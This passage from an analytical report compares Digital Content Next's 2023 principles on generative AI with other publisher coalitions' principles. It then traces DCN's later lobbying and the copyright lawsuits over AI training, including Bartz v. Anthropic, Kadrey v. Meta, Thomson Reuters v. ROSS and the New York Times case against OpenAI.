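DCN asks for the least on competition. The Alliance wants regulators to treat unlicensed use by a firm with market power in online distribution as evidence that the firm has broken competition law. This would help publishers considerably, because they could use a copyright complaint to support a monopoly case. The proposal also depends on the use having needed a licence, which developers dispute.

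The Global Principles include a rule that platforms must not discriminate against publishers based on how they allow their content to be used. This would presumably stop a search engine from demoting a newspaper that refused to let its articles into AI answers. DCN's principles leave that problem to general competition law.

### What DCN left out

DCN asked for fair compensation for the use of publishers' work. The Alliance also wants agreements to account for harm to publishers and the public, such as lost traffic and damage to a newspaper's reputation, and the Global Principles extend this to harm already done. The difference could affect the price. A fee for use might depend on how many articles a chatbot draws on, while a fee that covers harm would depend on how many readers the publisher lost, which is much harder to measure.

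The Alliance and the Global Principles both say that a licensing market already exists, but DCN's principles don't mention one. This omission is more surprising, because a working market helps publishers show harm under the fourth fair use factor.

Both also say that developers should build the principles into their systems from the beginning. For the Alliance, this includes designing systems that cannot expose paywalled articles. It also wants users to be able to stop companies from training on their conversations, a right that DCN's privacy principle does not include. DCN and the Alliance want the collection of personal data to be "minimal", while the Global Principles require only that it be lawful and fully disclosed.

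### The open letter of August 2023

An open letter to policymakers and industry leaders, dated 9 August, came between DCN's principles and the Global Principles. CEPIC's *Leading Media Organizations Call for Global AI Policy to Protect Editorial Integrity* (2023) reproduces the letter and lists its ten signatories: Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press, the European Pressphoto Agency, the European Publishers' Council, Gannett, Getty Images, the News/Media Alliance, the National Press Photographers Association, the National Writers Union and the Authors Guild. DCN did not sign, although the Associated Press had a seat on its board.

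The signatories wanted disclosure of all training sets and consent for the use of content in both training and outputs. They also asked for labels on AI-generated content and a right for media companies to negotiate collectively with AI developers, neither of which is in DCN's principles. The signatories included writers and photographers, and they ended the letter by asking for respect for the rights of "individual journalists" as well as media companies. DCN's principles mention creators but call for payment only to publishers.

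### What may explain the differences

The two associations probably differ on collective bargaining because their members differ. In its April release, the Alliance promoted the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let publishers bargain jointly with large platforms, and argued that publishers could not get fair deals on their own. That argument matters most to small local papers, and the Alliance has many of them as members. DCN's best-known members are big enough to negotiate alone, and Kint presented the principles partly as an aid to such talks. This may also be why DCN hedged on fair use, since a company hoping to sign a deal has some reason not to accuse the other side of breaking the law. These are inferences, as neither association has explained its choices.

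Differences in law are the more likely explanation for the Global Principles. Terms such as "very large online platforms" and "abuses of dominance" come from European regulation, and a text for publishers on several continents could hardly prescribe one rule on text and data mining (TDM) when their countries already had different ones. News Media Europe's *Principles of responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2024), which acknowledges the Global Principles as its inspiration, adapts them to a single legal system. It asks the European Commission to consider replacing the EU's TDM opt-out with an opt-in, and argues that AI deployers should not count as hosting services, which have a safe harbour under the EU's Digital Services Act.

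DCN may have left some points out only to keep its principles short. Three months after publishing them, it signed the Global Principles, which cover payment for harms, existing licensing markets and design, so it evidently had no strong objection to any of these. Its signature is weaker evidence of its views on opt-outs or a TDM exception limited to nonprofit and research use, because the Global Principles mention neither.

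## How has DCN pursued these aims since, and with what result?

Since June 2023 DCN has argued for the same positions in letters, official comments and posts on its website. It did not mention the principles in its October 2023 letter to the White House, its summary of its Copyright Office comments that month, or four posts from 2025 and 2026. These texts show what DCN wanted, but not whether the principles influenced anyone.

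### The letter and comments of October 2023

On 19 October 2023 DCN, the European Publishers Council and the News/Media Alliance wrote to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The G7 countries were drafting a code of conduct for AI developers, and the three associations wanted it to protect copyright owners. They attached the Global Principles to the letter instead of DCN's own (News/Media Alliance, 2023). They argued that a common international standard would make it harder for bad actors to evade national rules and would discourage countries from competing to have the weakest ones.

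The G7 released its code eleven days later, so the letter probably came too late to change much. One of the code's eleven points is that developers should respect intellectual property, but the code is voluntary and does not require payment.

DCN's comments to the Copyright Office, dated 30 October, were more modest than principle 3. Pedigo (2023), in *DCN submits comments on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that DCN asked the Office to say that training is "not per se a fair use" and to explain how each of the four factors applies to different kinds of training. A developer could agree that training is not automatically fair use and still expect to win every case. Copyright owners had filed more than ten lawsuits by then, and DCN hoped that guidance would help courts decide them quickly and encourage companies to buy licences.

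In May 2025, the Copyright Office gave DCN nearly all of this. It went through each fair use factor and concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It also thought that using vast amounts of copyrighted work commercially, to produce content that competes with it, goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially if the developer obtained the copies illegally. That view is close to what DCN had forecast for such uses.

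But the report does not bind courts, and the government has since turned against it. President Trump dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the report's release, and she has challenged her removal. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) calls her reasoning on market harm "threadbare" and says the court should give it no deference.

### Lobbying the Trump administration

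DCN next filed comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, in March 2025. Pedigo (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, argued that enforcing copyright would help the United States lead in AI. He cited a study in which copyright-based industries made up 12.31% of the economy and grew almost three times as fast as the economy overall between 2020 and 2023. Studies of this kind usually count software as a copyright industry, so part of that growth came from technology companies.

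Pedigo also accused AI companies of "reaping that which they do not sow", and wanted the law to deter this through copyright or "other appropriate means". The accusation recalls a 1918 Supreme Court case in which the Associated Press stopped a rival agency from taking its fresh news, even though nobody can own facts. A similar claim could cover factual summaries that copyright does not. But modern courts allow such claims only narrowly, and DCN has put far more effort into copyright.

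In November 2025 Pedigo replied to the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group with Google among its backers, which had asked the administration to treat all AI training as fair use. He correctly objected that fair use depends on the facts of each case. He also thought the companies would not need the president's help unless they doubted their legal position. That is less convincing, because people with good legal arguments lobby too. DCN itself spent $80,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025 and added AI to its declared issues, according to a summary by the tracking service Legis1.

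The administration adopted a position close to the Chamber's. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, which the Justice Department quotes, it said that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider frameworks for collective licensing, as long as the legislation does not settle when a licence is required. There is no evidence that the Chamber's request caused this, but DCN had clearly failed to persuade the White House.

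By June 2026 Pedigo had shifted his argument from payment for past work to investment in future work. He compared journalism to the chips and electricity that AI companies already pay for, and warned that publishers would gradually hire fewer reporters if the returns fell. The economic argument is reasonable, but he gave no figures on newsroom spending since ChatGPT's release. His main example, that few local news outlets have launched since social media took local news advertising, concerns a problem older than ChatGPT.

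### Was DCN right about fair use?

In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California issued the first rulings to test the forecast in principle 3, both in cases about books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training "transformative—spectacularly so" and held that it was fair use. He ruled separately that Anthropic's building of a general library from pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Because the authors won on how Anthropic had acquired the books, a developer that buys a copy of each book has little to fear from the decision.

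In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, because the authors suing Meta had hardly any evidence of market harm. He added that they could have won with a theory called market dilution, under which a model trained on books may help people produce so many competing books that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new books copies an old one. Chhabria thought this would generally require developers to pay copyright owners, but his view is not binding because he did not need the theory to decide the case. Contreras (2026), a scholar at the University of Utah, reads the ruling to mean that training is "usually not fair use" and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering" on the other side.

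Pedigo wrongly told DCN's readers that the two judges had ruled, for different reasons, "that AI models were likely developed unlawfully". Both judges accepted the fair use defence for training. Alsup's finding about the pirated library and Chhabria's remarks about future cases give the claim some basis, but neither amounts to a ruling that a model was unlawful. Pedigo contradicts the claim directly below it, where he reports that Alsup approved of training on lawfully acquired books and that Chhabria ruled for Meta. His argument that a chatbot can replace a news article more easily than a book is stronger.

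Copyright owners have done best in a case about a legal search engine. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS, each pairing a question with passages from court opinions graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions were based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short statements of the points of law in an opinion. ROSS trained its system on the memos to find the right passage when a lawyer asked a question.

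A Delaware court found that this was not fair use, and in March 2025 Pedigo wrote that the court had confirmed "that licensing is required" to train an AI system on copyrighted content. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, stressed that ROSS aspired to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She also noted that its AI was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing opinions.

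Pedigo's version was therefore too general. A company that copies a rival's material to build a substitute for it may need a licence, but that does not establish whether the developer of a general-purpose model needs one. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, thinks the decision has wider consequences, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use. It thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

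DCN's forecast has therefore been wrong so far about training generative models, but there have been very few rulings, and none involved a news publisher. The forecast also covered the models' outputs, which neither California ruling decided.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, is the case that matters most to DCN's members. The other plaintiffs are the publishers of the New York Daily News and several other papers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Together, the plaintiffs say the defendants infringed 10.8 million works. On 4 September 2026 all sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without trial on points where the important facts are undisputed.

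OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies heavily on how seldom ChatGPT repeats an article. The company's expert searched 20 million conversations for the publishers' work and found 24 verbatim passages, or about one per 830,000 conversations. The longest passage any expert found in these searches was 43 words. The publishers' experts also tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models unavailable to the public. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

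These figures come from OpenAI, a defendant, but it reports similar rates from the publishers' own experts. The figures make it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles for free. Summaries could still keep readers away, but OpenAI cites a study of individual users by the economist Avi Goldfarb, which found that adopting ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers have no empirical study showing the opposite.

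OpenAI also defends Browse, the ChatGPT feature that fetches web pages to answer a question, which covers much of what DCN meant by surfacing and synthesizing. It argues that Browse is fair use because it extracts facts, and that publishers had implicitly licensed the early copies. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that websites could block its browsing agent through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the Times discussed the announcement within nine days but did not impose a hard block until April 2024. If Stein accepts the implied license argument, a publisher's silence will count as permission, the opposite of the express authorization DCN demands.

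The publishers want Stein to judge each stage of the process separately, from collecting articles to answering users. One of their examples is an archive of more than 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI obtained under a licence limited to non-commercial research, education and technology development. According to PPC Land, they also argue market dilution in their brief. At OpenAI's published prices, generating a million short news articles would cost about $6,800. The Times says it spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. The gap explains why publishers are frightened, but the court will also want to know whether readers or advertisers switch to the cheap articles.

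The publishers must also address the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Times says the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). It also points out that a New York court must follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court, the Second Circuit, but is not bound by trial judges in California. The Third Circuit's decision on ROSS does not bind the New York court either, which limits how much that decision can help the Times.

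#### The government's intervention

The Justice Department had filed its statement three days before the motions. The department treats training and output as separate uses. It argues that training cannot replace anyone's article because it shows nothing to the public, and that courts can deal individually with the few outputs that copy too much. It rejects market dilution outright. The young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the department argues that under Chhabria's logic she would have owed him money for everything she later published. This comparison does not address Chhabria's main concern, which was scale, because one novelist who learns from another cannot flood the market.

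The statement is better for publishers than its conclusion suggests. According to a footnote, publishers can sell developers access to live, paywalled and proprietary content whether or not training is fair use, and some already do. DCN's members could therefore still sell this access if they lost the argument over training.

Sag (2026), a copyright scholar who later filed his own brief in support of fair use, thinks the department "mostly gets it right" (*DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* notes that the government avoided the question of pirated training data. Axios's *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that the filing took key agencies by surprise. Stein is free to disagree with the filing.

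#### Kint's reply

Kint responded on 8 September, calling the national security argument tech lobbying in disguise. He argued that because fair use is a defence, the companies must prove the absence of harm for particular uses of particular works. He also said that OpenAI had allegedly built one of its datasets, WebText, by favouring pages that people had already selected for quality, which suggests that it valued professional writing and did not treat all web pages alike. Finally, he argued that every AI company gains from reliable journalism but would prefer that its competitors pay for it.

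The last point is the strongest, because it explains why voluntary deals may not produce enough money even if the whole industry needs the news. On harm, Kint is right that growing traffic at the Times does not prove ChatGPT took none away. But he left out Goldfarb's study, which tries to answer that objection. His tone had also hardened since 2023, when he mostly encouraged negotiation, and he now wrote of OpenAI's "theft".

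#### Where the case stands

Both sides filed replies to each other's motions on 23 October. In Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the publishers warn of a world where technology companies may freely copy entire articles. A week later, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting its position. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists CCIA, the EFF, Authors Alliance and Public Knowledge among the contributors, and reports that OpenAI mentioned no briefs supporting the publishers.

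OpenAI also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party. The foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models is probably fair, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. A ruling that followed this view would reject what DCN wanted for training and grant much of what it wanted for surfacing.

The final written arguments were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Stein had not ruled when Rijo wrote on 2 November, and there was no sign of a decision by early December 2026. Any trial would be in 2027 at the earliest.

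### Licences, disclosure and competition

Some of DCN's members have licensed their work to AI developers without waiting for the courts to rule. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, a month after the principles came out. The Times has sued three AI companies and licensed its work to a fourth. Disney, a member in 2023, has sued the image generator Midjourney. In December 2025 it agreed to let OpenAI's video generator Sora use its characters, as PYMNTS reported, but it also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so the deal was not simply a developer paying a copyright owner.

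The closest match in Congress to principle 4, on disclosure, is the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. Under the bill, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could subpoena the training records. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work, much as the Global Principles propose. The bill would help publishers that already suspect their work was used, whereas DCN wanted developers to disclose regardless of any suspicion. DCN's role in this or any other bill is hard to trace because its lobbying disclosure for late 2025 named no specific legislation.

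Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, have made competition a more urgent concern. Digital Content Next argued in August 2025 that Google's push into AI was hurting publishers' traffic. PPC Land cites a randomised study that found a 39.8% loss of clicks to publishers. Because a site's traffic can fall for many other reasons, random assignment makes this better evidence of harm than anything the publishers have made public about ChatGPT.

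On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews without paying fairly for it, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search. DCN published its view of the inquiry the same day. Judge Mehta had refused to give publishers this choice in the American case against Google, so the inquiry gives DCN's members a second chance to win it.
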